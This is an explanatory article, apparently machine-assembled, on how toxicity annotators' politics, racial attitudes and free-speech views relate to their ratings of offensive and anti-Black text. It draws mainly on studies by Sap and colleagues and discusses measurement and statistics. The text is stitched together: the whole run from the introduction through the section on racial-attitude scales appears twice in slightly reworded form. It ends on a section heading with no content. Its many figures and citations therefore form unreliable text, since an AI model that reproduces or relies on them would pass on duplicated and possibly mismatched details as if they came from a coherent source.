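# How annotators' political ideology and social attitudes predict their toxicity ratings

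## What is rated, and how annotators' politics and attitudes are measured

Toxicity annotators, also called raters, read posts or comments and record how offensive, hateful, racist or otherwise toxic each one is. Many are crowd workers on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers and platforms use their labels to train and test classifiers, the programs that flag abusive text automatically. Annotators often disagree. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness or ambiguous texts, but some is correlated with annotators' politics, racial attitudes, views on free speech and attachment to tradition. Most of the evidence for this correlation comes from the United States, and the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

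### From several ratings to one label

Usually, several annotators rate each item (a single post or comment), and the researchers combine their ratings into one label. If three of five annotators rate a comment as toxic, a majority vote labels it toxic, and the label doesn't show that two people disagreed. Averaging hides disagreement too. On a five-point scale, ratings of 1, 1, 2, 5 and 5 have the same mean (2.8) as ratings of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2, even though the first group is sharply divided and the second nearly agrees on a middling score.

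In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful and abusive text. Dataset creators settled disagreements between annotators by simple majority in 48 cases, by bringing in extra annotators in 27, and by holding meetings in eight. In nine, they discarded the items on which annotators disagreed, where a political difference would be most likely to show. More than half of the datasets (78) came with no information about who the annotators were, and only three came with their political leanings, so nobody can check whether the labels in the rest lean left or right.

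The number of annotators per item is also small. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) uses an offensive-language dataset with about four ratings per item (no, maybe or yes) and a hate speech dataset with five ratings for most items. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four datasets that include every annotator's individual answers. After cleaning, the datasets averaged from 4 to nearly 32 annotators per item.

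### The question and the instructions

"Toxicity" covers several different questions, and people can answer them differently about the same text. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, the best-known work on annotators' attitudes, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked each participant three questions about a post: how toxic, hateful, disrespectful or offensive it seemed to them, how much it could seem so to anyone, and how racist it was. Answers to the first two questions were so similar that the researchers averaged them into one offensiveness rating. Offensiveness and racism ratings had a correlation of 0.80 (on a measure explained below) for posts with anti-Black content. The correlation was only 0.41 for posts in African American English (AAE), a set of rule-governed varieties of US English spoken mainly by Black Americans, and 0.31 for posts that merely contained swearwords. A result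 for one question therefore may not hold for another, especially on posts that are in AAE or contain swearwords.

Other datasets use narrower ratings. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) lists ten separate ratings in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, including respect, insult, humiliation, dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Whether a platform should remove a post is a separate question about policy, since an annotator can find a post vile and still want it left up.

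Annotation instructions can invite each annotator's own opinion or impose one definition on everybody. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these approaches descriptive and prescriptive annotation. To show the difference, they randomly split 60 annotators in the United Kingdom into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group judged whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to judge whether it met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a one-sentence definition.

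Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for unanimity), was 0.20 in the descriptive group and 0.78 in the prescriptive one. It was 0.15 in the control group, which received only a short definition, so the increase came from the long guidelines and the short definition did not raise agreement. The researchers deliberately picked posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one, so all the figures would be higher on ordinary data, but the comparison between groups is still valid. They did not record the annotators' politics, so the experiment cannot show whether the guidelines narrowed political differences in particular.

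Guidelines do not always work this well. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, gave 43 UK crowd workers the relevant parts of the original instructions for two datasets of sexist and misogynistic text. The workers' agreement, measured with a similar statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.02, barely better than chance.

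Röttger and colleagues sorted 11 English-language datasets by type of instruction and placed the data of Sap and colleagues at the descriptive end, meaning that annotators were free to use their own judgment. Some of the most cited findings about annotators' attitudes therefore come from this setting, and the effects may not be the same size when annotators must follow strict rules.

### Ideology and party

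The quickest way to measure ideology is self-placement, in which respondents mark where they stand between liberal and conservative. Sap and colleagues treated the answer as a scale from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). But people also use these labels to show which group they belong to, and someone may identify as conservative while holding a mix of liberal and conservative views on policy.

Party affiliation is a category rather than a scale. *Tolerance for the Free Speech of Outgroup Partisans* (2023) sorts Americans into Republicans, Democrats, Independents and others, and compares how strongly each group agrees that they would never support restricting anyone's speech. Republicans scored 0.67 points above Democrats on a five-point scale. Party and ideology overlap but are not the same, since an Independent may be more conservative than many Republicans.

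Researchers can also build a score from answers to policy questions, for instance on taxes, abortion and immigration. This avoids the problem of labels, but the result depends on which issues are included. The score also puts people who are left-wing on economics and traditional on family life in the middle of the scale, next to those who have no strong views.

### Racial attitudes, and the dispute over what the scales measure

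Americans' agreement with blatantly racist statements has fallen so far that these statements no longer measure prejudice well. Feldman and Huddy (2005), in *Racial Resentment and White Opposition to Race Conscious Programs*, trace how this decline led researchers to the idea of a "new racism", a subtler prejudice that white people express through opposition to Black demands and resentment at what they see as special treatment. McConahay's Modern Racism Scale (1986) measures this kind of prejudice, as do the symbolic racism and racial resentment scales, which share many of its ideas and some of its items.

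Sap and colleagues used five items from the Modern Racism Scale, each answered from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much so"). One states that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States, and another that minorities push too hard for equal rights. Agreeing with a third, that the anger of racial minorities is easy to understand, indicates less racist beliefs, so the researchers reversed its score before adding it to the total. This total, the racist-beliefs score, measures agreement with the statements, and most participants scored low.

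Researchers have long disagreed about whether endorsing symbolic-racism items amounts to racism. Replication Index's *Can We Measure Racism?* (2020) discusses a typical item: Irish, Italian and Jewish Americans overcame prejudice and worked their way up, and Black Americans should do the same without special favours. A respondent could agree out of hostility to Black people, or because they believe the government should do no favours for anybody. According to Replication Index, Feldman and Huddy hold that items like this have two components, only one of which is purely racial.

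In 2017, Carney and Enos tried to separate conservatism from racial prejudice by replacing Black people in the racial resentment items with other groups, such as Albanians. If conservatives also score high on that version, dislike of Black people in particular cannot be the whole explanation. Vanderbilt Political Review's *Can We Measure Racial Resentment* reports that the results were consistent with the view that conservatives would score higher regardless of their prejudices.

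Other evidence suggests that symbolic-racism scales measure more than conservatism. In US national samples, white respondents' scores predicted opposition to policies that help Black people even after researchers controlled for conservatism and attitudes to limited government. In an experiment that varied a policy's beneficiaries, the scores predicted opposition when the beneficiaries were Black people but not when they were women. A general dislike of government help should have predicted opposition in both cases. Kam (2019) points to another interpretation, based on earlier work with Burge. That work found that among both Black and white respondents, high scorers tend to blame Black Americans' unequal status on individual failings, while low scorers blame racism and discrimination. On this interpretation, the items measure how people explain inequality, which may or may not go with animosity.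 No camp has shown that the scales measure only prejudice or only conservatism, so it is sensible to assume they measure some of each.

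## What is rated, and how annotators' politics and attitudes are measured

Toxicity annotators, also called raters, read posts or comments and record how offensive, hateful, racist or otherwise toxic each one is. They are often crowd workers on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers and platforms use their labels to train classifiers that flag abusive text automatically, and to check how well those classifiers perform. Annotators often disagree. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and ambiguous texts, but part of it is associated with annotators' politics, racial attitudes, views on free speech and attachment to tradition. Most of the evidence for this association comes from the United States, so it may not hold elsewhere.

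### From several ratings to one label

Usually several annotators rate each item (a single post or comment), and the researchers then combine their ratings into one label. If three of five annotators mark a comment "toxic" and two do not, a majority vote records it as toxic and drops the two dissenting ratings. Averaging also hides disagreement. On a five-point scale, ratings of 1, 1, 2, 5 and 5 have the same mean (2.8) as ratings of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2, although the first group is sharply split and the second nearly agrees on a middle rating.

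*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful and abusive text. To settle disagreements between annotators, the creators of 48 datasets took the majority label, those of 27 brought in extra annotators, and those of eight held meetings. Those of nine discarded the items annotators disagreed on, where a political difference would be most likely to show. Of the 135 datasets, 78 include no information about the annotators and only three include the annotators' political leanings, so for nearly all of them nobody can check whether the labels lean politically.

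The number of annotators per item is usually small as well. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) uses an offensive-language dataset with about four ratings per item (no, maybe or yes) and a hate speech dataset in which most items have five ratings. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets that include every annotator's individual answers. After cleaning, the mean number of annotators per item ranged from 4 to nearly 32 across the datasets.

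### The question and the instructions

"Toxicity" covers several different questions, and people can answer them differently about the same text. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked each of their US participants three questions about a post: how toxic, hateful, disrespectful or offensive it seemed to them; how much it could seem so to anyone; and how racist it was. Answers to the first two questions were so similar that the researchers averaged them into one offensiveness rating. The correlation (explained below) between offensiveness and racism ratings was 0.80 on posts with anti-Black content and 0.31 on posts that merely contained swearwords. It was 0.41 on posts in African American English (AAE), a set of rule-governed varieties of US English spoken mainly by Black Americans. A result for one question may therefore not hold for another, especially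 on posts that are in AAE or merely contain swearwords.

Other datasets use more specific ratings. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) lists ten separate ratings in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, including respect, insult, humiliation, dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Whether a platform should remove a post is a separate question about policy, because an annotator can find a post vile and still want it left up.

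In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation instructions, which invite annotators' own opinions, from prescriptive ones, which impose a single definition on everyone. To show the difference, they randomly split 60 annotators in the United Kingdom into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group judged whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group judged whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a one-sentence definition.

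Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for unanimity), was 0.20 in the descriptive group and 0.78 in the prescriptive one. The short definition given to the control group did not raise agreement (0.15), so the prescriptive group's higher agreement came from its long guidelines. The researchers had picked posts on which earlier annotators split two to one, so agreement on ordinary data would probably be higher, but the comparison between groups still holds. They did not record the annotators' politics, so the experiment cannot show whether the guidelines narrowed *political* differences in particular.

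Guidelines do not always work this well. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, gave 43 UK crowd workers the relevant parts of the original instructions for two datasets of sexist and misogynistic text. The workers' agreement, measured with a similar statistic (Krippendorff's alpha), was 0.02, barely better than chance.

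Röttger and colleagues sorted English-language datasets by type of instruction and placed the data of Sap and colleagues at the descriptive end, where annotators are free to use their own judgment. Attitudes may not matter as much when annotators have to follow strict rules.

### Ideology and party

The quickest way to measure ideology is self-placement, in which respondents mark their position between liberal and conservative. Sap and colleagues' scale runs from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). However, people also use these labels to express group membership, and someone who identifies as conservative may hold a mix of liberal and conservative views on policy.

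Party affiliation is a category rather than a scale. *Tolerance for the Free Speech of Outgroup Partisans* (2023) sorts Americans into Republicans, Democrats, Independents and others, and compares how strongly members of each group agree that they would never support restricting anyone's speech. Republicans scored 0.67 points higher than Democrats on a five-point scale. Party and ideology overlap but are not the same, since an Independent may be more conservative than many Republicans.

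Researchers can also build a score from policy questions, for instance on taxes, abortion and immigration. This avoids the problem of labels, but the score then depends on which issues are included. It also puts people who are left-wing on economics and traditional on family life in the middle of the scale, next to people with no strong views.

### Racial attitudes, and the dispute over what the scales measure

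Americans' agreement with blatantly racist statements has fallen so far that researchers suspect such statements no longer measure prejudice well. *Racial Resentment and White Opposition to Race Conscious Programs* (Feldman and Huddy, 2005) traces how this led to the idea of a "new racism", a subtler prejudice that white people express by opposing Black demands and resenting what they see as special treatment. McConahay's Modern Racism Scale (1986) is meant to measure this kind of prejudice, as are the symbolic racism and racial resentment scales, which share its origins and have similar items.

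Sap and colleagues used five items from the Modern Racism Scale, each answered from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much so"). One states that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States, and another that minorities push too hard for equal rights. Agreeing with a third item, that the anger of minorities is easy to understand, indicates less racist beliefs, so researchers reverse its score before adding it to the others. The total is the racist-beliefs score, and participants' scores clustered toward the low end.

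Researchers have long disagreed about whether agreeing with symbolic-racism items amounts to racism. One such item, discussed in Replication Index's *Can We Measure Racism?* (2020), is the statement that Irish, Italian and Jewish Americans overcame prejudice and worked their way up, and that Black Americans should do the same without special favours. A respondent could agree out of hostility to Black people, or because they believe the government should do no favours for anybody. According to Replication Index, Feldman and Huddy hold that items like this have two components, only one of which is purely racial.

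In 2017, Carney and Enos tried to separate racial prejudice from conservatism by replacing Black people in the racial resentment items with other groups, such as Albanians. If conservatives also score high on that version, dislike of Black people in particular cannot fully explain their scores. Vanderbilt Political Review's *Can We Measure Racial Resentment* reports that the results were consistent with the view that conservatives would score higher regardless of prejudice.

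Other evidence suggests that symbolic-racism scales measure more than conservatism. In US national samples, white respondents' scores predicted opposition to policies that help Black people even after researchers controlled for conservatism and attitudes to limited government. In an experiment that varied who benefited from a policy, the scores predicted respondents' views when the beneficiaries were Black people but not when they were women. A general dislike of government help should have shown up in both cases. Kam (2019) cites earlier work with Burge that supports a third reading. Among both Black and white respondents, high scorers tend to blame Black Americans' unequal status on individual failings, while low scorers blame racism and discrimination. On this reading, the items measure beliefs about why inequality exists, which may or may not go with animosity. Neither side has shown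 that the scales measure only prejudice or only conservatism, and it seems safest to assume they measure some of each.

The Modern Racism Scale also has more ordinary problems. Fazio, Dunton and Jackson (1995) call it "purportedly" nonreactive, meaning that people supposedly do not adjust their answers to look better. Migetz, in *Reassessing the Modern Racism Scale in Modern Times*, found signs that its validity may be declining under ordinary conditions. Henry, in *The Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale*, explains that he and Sears built their replacement in response to many critiques of the older items, and gave it a format that makes it harder to answer without thinking.

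### Free speech, harm, tradition and authority

Free-speech belief is the view that even offensive or hateful speech should go unrestricted. Harm belief is the view that hate speech injures the people it targets. Sap and colleagues measured both with scales that they credit in one place to Cowan and Khatchadourian and in another to Cowan, Resendez and colleagues (2002), in *Hate Speech and Constitutional Protection*. On the free-speech scale, respondents say whether protecting free speech matters more than protecting people's feelings. On the harm scale, they say whether offensive language encourages discrimination against minorities. (The printed free-speech scale also has an item in favour of removing offensive posts with no note that its score needs flipping, presumably a slip.)

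A person can value free speech and also sympathise with the targets of hateful speech, and feel the conflict (Downs, 2012), so these attitudes are not opposite ends of one scale. Answers may also depend on what a respondent has just been thinking about. Cowan and colleagues designed their experiment around the hypothesis that reminding people of one value would strengthen its influence on their attitudes. In the main survey by Sap and colleagues, participants rated 15 posts, five of them anti-Black, before they reached the attitude questions, so the posts may have affected their answers. The harm scale has a further weakness as a predictor, because asking whether offensive language harms minorities is close to asking what the rating task is meant to find out.

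To measure traditionalism, the researchers used a four-item version of a longer scale. Participants rated how important principles such as honouring parents and elders, or being obedient and dutiful, were in guiding their lives. The researchers wrote and validated their own four items for language purism, the belief that there is a correct way to use English. Respondents say, for example, whether simple grammar mistakes annoy them. In a follow-up study, the researchers shortened every scale to the single item that had best predicted toxicity ratings in the first study. This takes annotators less effort, but one answer is a noisier measure than several, and an item chosen because it predicted well before is likely to do somewhat worse on new data.

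Jiang and colleagues drew on a different tradition in social psychology, using short scales of right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) and social dominance orientation (SDO). RWA combines submission to authority, attachment to conventional norms and hostility to people who break them. SDO is a preference for hierarchy between social groups, including the view that inequality between them is natural or inevitable. The researchers also used a five-question scale of hostile neosexism, which covers beliefs such as the view that feminist-driven changes put men at an unfair disadvantage. They chose not to use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a popular survey of moral values, because critics found that answers to items meant to measure the same value were not consistent enough with one another. But an RWA score is ambiguous, because two people can reach the same total, one through deference and the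 other through hostility. And since the researchers sorted 43 annotators into bands such as low, moderate and high, each band can hold only a handful of people.

### Reading the numbers

Pearson's r measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Its square, r², is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. For example, in the correlations between politics and the attitude scales among Sap and colleagues' 641 US participants, a positive r means that conservatives scored higher on the scale.

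| Scale | r with conservative politics | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Harm of hate speech | −0.57 | 0.32 |
| Traditionalism | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Free speech | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Language purism | 0.26 | 0.07 |

Annotators' politics and their racist-beliefs scores share about half their variation, which is a lot for two survey measures, while politics is only very weakly related to their feelings about grammar. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, so an r of 0.1 leaves 99% unexplained. Correlations based on each annotator's average over five posts will usually be stronger than those based on individual ratings, because an average is steadier than a single rating.

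Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread within a group. If liberals rate a set of posts 3.5 on average and conservatives 3.0, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1, then d is 0.5. With groups of equal size, that corresponds to an r of about 0.24, which means that political group accounts for about 6% of the variation in ratings and the two groups' ratings overlap heavily.

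Neither statistic copes well with the fact that each annotator rates many items and each item has many annotators. If ten people rate 100 posts apiece, there are 1,000 ratings but still only ten people's worth of information about attitudes. A mixed-effects model deals with this by giving each annotator and each item a baseline of their own, called a random intercept:

rating = general baseline + b × attitude + annotator intercept + item intercept + error

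Suppose the general baseline is 3.0 and b is −0.2. An annotator with an attitude score of 2, who tends to rate everything half a point high, reads a post that most people rate one point above average. The model predicts a rating of 3.0 − 0.4 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 4.1. Researchers want to estimate b, which measures how ratings change with the attitude after accounting for how severely each annotator rates in general and how toxic each post is generally rated.

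Many studies leave out one or both sets of intercepts. Sap and colleagues, in their follow-up study, and Jiang and colleagues used annotator intercepts without item intercepts. Of three earlier regression studies that Maurer and colleagues compare with their own, two had no random intercepts and one had them for items only. Without annotator intercepts, a model treats repeated answers from one person as independent evidence and understates the uncertainty in b. When annotators see different posts, leaving out item intercepts can make a group look stricter than it is because it happened to get more toxic posts.

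A last hazard is testing many things at once. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05). In 20 independent tests on pure noise, the probability of at least one "significant" result is 64%. Corrections for this make the test stricter. In the sexism data of Jiang and colleagues, the gender effect had a p value of 0.032, the fourth smallest of nine. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings, multiplies this by 9/4, and the resulting 0.073 was no longer significant. The stricter Holm method, which Sap and colleagues used, guards against even one false alarm. It would multiply the smallest p value in the same table, 0.006, by nine, giving 0.054, which is also just above the threshold. Several results in this field are close enough to the threshold for the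 choice of correction to matter.

No statistical correction can show that an association is causal. Röttger and colleagues assigned instructions at random, so they can attribute the difference in agreement to the instructions, but researchers can't assign ideology that way. Conservative and liberal annotators may also differ in age, religion, region and familiarity with the dialect they are rating, and any of these could explain a gap in their ratings. Researchers can add such traits to the model if they recorded them. Even then, separating politics from the racist-beliefs score depends on annotators who don't fit the usual pattern, such as conservatives with low scores, and a small pool may include very few of them.

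## Racial attitudes and ratings of anti-Black text

In the United States, annotators who deny racial inequality or resent minorities tend to rate anti-Black text as less offensive and less racist than other annotators do. The most detailed evidence comes from two online studies by Sap and colleagues. In one, 641 people each rated the same 15 posts. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Both studies found this pattern for racial attitudes, but their results for political ideology differed.

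### The 15-post study

The researchers wanted to know which kinds of text each attitude matters for, so they looked for five anti-Black posts, five in AAE and five with swearwords that each belonged to only one of these kinds. They took the anti-Black candidates from a collection by Zevallos (2017) and the rest from a large set of tweets. Three trained research assistants judged whether each candidate contained vulgar language and whether it was offensive to minorities, and the researchers chose the final posts from those on which all three agreed.

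None of the five anti-Black posts contains a slur or a threat. One writer asks why there is no white history month or white pride day, and another denies getting government benefits just for being white. A third says they would rather not have a Black doctor, a fourth plays down anti-Black racism by saying that Italians once faced the same treatment, and a fifth jokes that white people are safe from AIDS in Africa. The writers could try to pass off any of these posts as a joke, a complaint or a personal preference, so the results may not carry over to open abuse.

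Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk are mostly white and lean liberal. To get a more varied pool, the researchers first ran a very short survey of workers' race and politics. Its title encouraged people of colour and conservatives to take part, and emphasised free speech in some rounds of recruitment and hate speech in others. Only Black workers, white liberals and white conservatives could go on to the main study, which ran for about four weeks in March and April 2021. Of the 641 participants, 85% were white and 13% (about 83) were Black, while 59% were liberal and 29% (about 186) were conservative.

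This pool does not represent the American public or a typical set of annotators. A survey advertised as being about free speech or hate speech may attract people with firm opinions on those subjects. Recruiting people with contrasting politics tends to produce larger correlations than a more uniform pool would. The design's one big advantage is that everyone rated the same posts, so no group could look lenient merely because it got milder ones.

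Participants rated each post's offensiveness and racism, then filled in the attitude scales described earlier and two others, for empathy and altruism. Empathy is the tendency to share other people's feelings and see things from their side. The altruism scale's two items are about social justice and equality, so it measures something closer to a political value than to everyday kindness. Three attention checks helped identify careless participants.

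The researchers averaged each participant's ratings of the five anti-Black posts and correlated these averages with each trait separately. They had predicted the direction of the associations for racist beliefs, harm belief, free-speech belief and politics, and they applied the Holm correction only to the other associations. In the table, a negative r means that people who scored higher on the trait tended to give lower ratings.

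| Annotator trait | Offensiveness ratings | Racism ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.513 | r = −0.574 |
| Harm belief | r = 0.451 | r = 0.528 |
| Free-speech belief | r = −0.394 | r = −0.467 |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.374 | r = −0.441 |
| Altruism | r = 0.380 | r = 0.441 |
| Empathy | r = 0.285 | r = 0.286 |
| Traditionalism | r = −0.206 | r = −0.237 |
| Language purism | r = −0.154 | r = −0.167 |
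| Women compared with men | d = 0.321 | d = 0.341 |
| Black compared with white annotators | d = 0.301 | not significant |

With 641 participants, even a correlation of 0.1 is statistically significant, so the sizes of the correlations are more informative than the significance tests. Squaring the correlations for the racism ratings shows that racist-beliefs scores account for about 33% of the variation in how racist annotators found the posts on average, and conservative politics accounts for about 19%. These shares overlap, so they can't be added together.

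Gender and race account for much less of the variation. The gender difference in racism ratings (d = 0.341) corresponds to about 3% of the variation. The race difference in offensiveness ratings corresponds to about 1%, partly because so few participants were Black.

All eight attitude and political measures are more strongly related to racism ratings than to offensiveness ratings, although the difference for empathy is negligible. This may be partly because the offensiveness score averages ratings of "offensive to you" and "offensive to anyone". A person who sees nothing wrong with a post can still recognise that others would, so averaging the two may have hidden some of the disagreement. On the anti-Black posts, "you" ratings correlated with racism ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.70 for "anyone" ratings.

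Ratings of the other ten posts suggest that people with high racist-beliefs scores gave low ratings specifically to anti-Black posts, rather than being lenient in general. Racist-beliefs scores had no significant relation to how offensive people found the posts in AAE or the posts with swearwords, and high scorers rated the AAE posts as very slightly *more* racist (r = 0.089).

### A difference of degree

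The anti-Black posts received a mean offensiveness rating of 3.59 out of 5 from White participants and 3.85 from Black participants. Participants as a whole also rated these posts as far more offensive and more racist than the posts in AAE or with swearwords (d = 2.4 to 3.6). These averages do not look like a split between people who condemn the posts and people who see no problem with them, which a correlation of −0.5 can suggest.

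The correlation of −0.513 between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings means that a person whose racist-beliefs score is one standard deviation above average should rate the posts roughly 0.44 points below average, at around 3.2. A person one standard deviation below average should rate them at around 4.1. Both ratings are above the midpoint of the scale. These estimates use a standard deviation of about 0.86 for the offensiveness ratings, calculated from the 0.26-point gap between Black and white participants, which is equivalent to a d of 0.301.

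These estimates assume a straight-line relation, which may fit badly at the ends of the scale because most racist-beliefs scores cluster near the bottom. The few people with very high scores may well have rated the posts much lower. Most of the pool, however, disagreed about how offensive the posts were, not whether they were offensive. That can still affect a dataset. If its creators count a comment as toxic only when the mean rating is above 3.5, groups averaging 3.2 and 4.1 will produce opposite labels.

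The correlations also don't show whose ratings are right. An annotator may give a low rating because they miss what a post implies about Black people, because they understand it and agree, or because they use the word "racist" only for deliberate hatred. The research assistants had all judged the anti-Black posts offensive to minorities, which is some reason to think very low ratings are mistakes. But the assistants answered a yes-or-no question about offence, so their judgments can't show whether a post deserves a 3 or a 5 for racism.

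### The 571-post study

Five posts are too few to support conclusions about anti-Black text in general. The researchers' follow-up study used 571 posts from two existing collections, including 113 that earlier annotators had labelled as anti-Black. These posts could also contain swearwords or slurs, as posts in real datasets often do. The researchers left out anti-Black posts in AAE because it is hard to interpret hostile-sounding language that members of a group use among themselves.

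Of the 173 participants, 76% were white and 20% were Black; 54% were liberal and 30% were conservative. The researchers assigned each post to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. They removed 255 ratings from people who failed an attention check, which left 3,171. They used mixed-effects models because participants rated different numbers of posts, and again tested one trait at a time. The table gives the coefficients for anti-Black posts after the Holm correction.

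| Annotator trait | Offensiveness ratings | Racism ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.131 | −0.185 |
| Harm belief | 0.117 (near-significant) | 0.154 |
| Free-speech belief | not significant | −0.138 (near-significant) |
| Conservative politics | not significant | not significant |

"Near-significant" here means a p value between 0.05 and 0.075, which is not significant by the usual convention. The coefficients are slopes, not correlations, and their size depends on the units of measurement, so the difference between 0.574 and 0.185 does not show that the effect of racist beliefs shrank. If the researchers entered the answers on their original five-point scales, a slope of −0.185 would mean that the racism ratings of people at opposite ends of the racist-beliefs question differed by about 0.74 points.

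The relation with racist beliefs therefore also appeared in a broader set of posts, with new participants and only one question to measure the attitude. The paper's main results table for these posts does not include conservatism, and the full table in the appendix lists it as not significant for either rating. Gender, race, empathy, altruism, traditionalism and language purism were not significant either. The paper's headline finding that more conservative annotators rate anti-Black language as less toxic is supported only by the 15-post study.

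This study could easily have missed a moderate effect of politics because its sample was relatively small. The 113 anti-Black posts received at most 678 ratings, or about four per participant, while the 15-post study had 3,205 ratings of anti-Black posts from nearly four times as many people. The difference between the significant coefficient for racist beliefs and the non-significant one for politics may also be due to chance, and the researchers did not test it.

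Swearwords could also have hidden an effect. In the 15-post study, conservatives rated anti-Black posts lower than liberals did but rated posts with swearwords slightly higher. These tendencies may partly cancel out when a post is both anti-Black and vulgar. The results for traditionalism fit this explanation. In the 15-post study, it too was associated with lower ratings of anti-Black posts and higher ratings of swearwords, and in the 571-post study it had no significant relation to ratings of anti-Black posts. Racist beliefs had no significant relation to ratings of swearwords, so their relation to ratings of anti-Black posts was less likely to be hidden this way.

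This can't be the whole explanation, because empathy and altruism had no significant relation to ratings of swearwords either, yet their relation to ratings of anti-Black posts also lost significance. A more direct test would compare anti-Black posts that contain swearwords with those that do not.

### Do racial attitudes explain the effect of politics?

Conservatives in the 15-post study gave anti-Black posts lower ratings and had higher racist-beliefs scores. Racial attitudes may explain the political difference, but Sap and colleagues tested one trait at a time, so their published analyses can't show whether politics still predicts ratings among annotators with the same racial attitudes.

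Their correlations do allow a rough check, using what statisticians call a partial correlation. It estimates how closely two quantities move together after removing the part of each that a third quantity predicts:

partial r = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between politics and racism ratings (−0.441), r₂ is the correlation between racist beliefs and racism ratings (−0.574), and r₃ is the correlation between racist beliefs and politics (0.703). Controlling for racist beliefs, the correlation between politics and racism ratings is about −0.06, which would not be statistically significant with 641 people. The correlation between racist beliefs and racism ratings is about −0.41 after controlling for politics. On these figures, an annotator's politics adds almost nothing to a prediction of their racism ratings once their racist-beliefs score is known, while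 the score still helps predict ratings among people with the same politics.

This suggests, but does not establish, that racial attitudes are the reason conservatives give lower ratings. Items of this kind may partly measure conservatism, which is the issue in the dispute over symbolic-racism scales. If the racist-beliefs score partly measures ideology, then holding it constant removes part of ideology's effect on the ratings.

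The racist-beliefs score combines answers to five questions about race, while the politics measure is a broad self-description that also covers views on taxes and foreign policy. When two overlapping measures are used together to predict the same outcome, the one that is more precise and more closely matched to that outcome tends to appear the stronger predictor, even if both reflect the same underlying outlook.

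It is also not known whether people adopt views about race from their political side or choose a side partly because of those views. If politics shapes racial attitudes, and those attitudes shape ratings, then politics affects ratings even though its partial correlation with them is close to zero. A model that includes both traits can't separate these possibilities. Researchers would need to follow people over time, or change one trait without changing the other.

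Free-speech belief also correlates with racist beliefs (r = 0.57). In *Research shows prejudice, not principle, often underpins 'free-speech defense' of racist language*, Lynch (2017) reports that the psychologists Mark White and Christian Crandall found that explicit racial prejudice reliably predicts whether people defend racist expression on free-speech grounds. Some of the correlation between free-speech belief and low ratings may therefore come from racial attitudes, but probably not all of it, because the same rough calculation leaves free-speech belief with a partial correlation of about −0.21 with racism ratings.

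Roussos and Dovidio (2018), in *Hate Speech Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examined how racial attitudes and free-speech beliefs influence people's perceptions of racially motivated threats of violence. Sap and colleagues cite it among work linking conservative ideology, support for unrestricted speech and racial prejudice with less willingness to accept the term "hate speech". Such threats are much more serious than a complaint about white history month, so the question of who sees racism in a text applies to more than mild or deniable remarks.

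### Posts that resemble the attitude scale

The correlation with racist beliefs may be inflated because some of the posts in the 15-post study resemble items on the scale. The scale includes a denial that discrimination is still a problem in the United States, and one post plays down anti-Black racism. The scale also includes two claims that minorities have received more than they deserve, one about economic gains and the other about respect from the government and media. The post about government benefits and the one about white history month draw on similar grievances.

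Someone who believes that minorities get too much respect will probably have some sympathy with the demand for a white history month, and people rarely call a view racist if they hold it themselves. The rating task and the attitude scale therefore partly measure the same opinion, so a strong correlation is unsurprising. Participants may also have tried to be consistent with the ratings they had just given, which would have strengthened the correlation.

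The remaining two posts, about Black doctors and AIDS in Africa, have no obvious counterpart on the scale. If the other three posts' resemblance to scale items inflates the correlation, racist-beliefs scores should predict ratings of those three better than ratings of these two. The published correlations use ratings averaged over all five posts, so testing this would require the ratings for each post.

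Racist beliefs also predicted ratings of anti-Black posts in the 571-post study, which offers some reassurance because those posts came from a different source. But the researchers chose that study's one racist-beliefs question by its correlation with ratings in the 15-post study. If a question correlated more strongly with those ratings because it resembled the five posts, the researchers were likely to pick it.

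Some overlap is also part of what the researchers set out to measure. They wanted to know whether people's beliefs about race affect what they call racist, and a belief that discrimination is over is directly relevant to how someone rates a post that belittles discrimination. The overlap becomes a problem when readers take the correlation as a measure of how much prejudice distorts judgments of anti-Black text in general. Posts that express contempt without making any claim about racial inequality would test that better.

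### Annotators' race is a poor substitute for their attitudes

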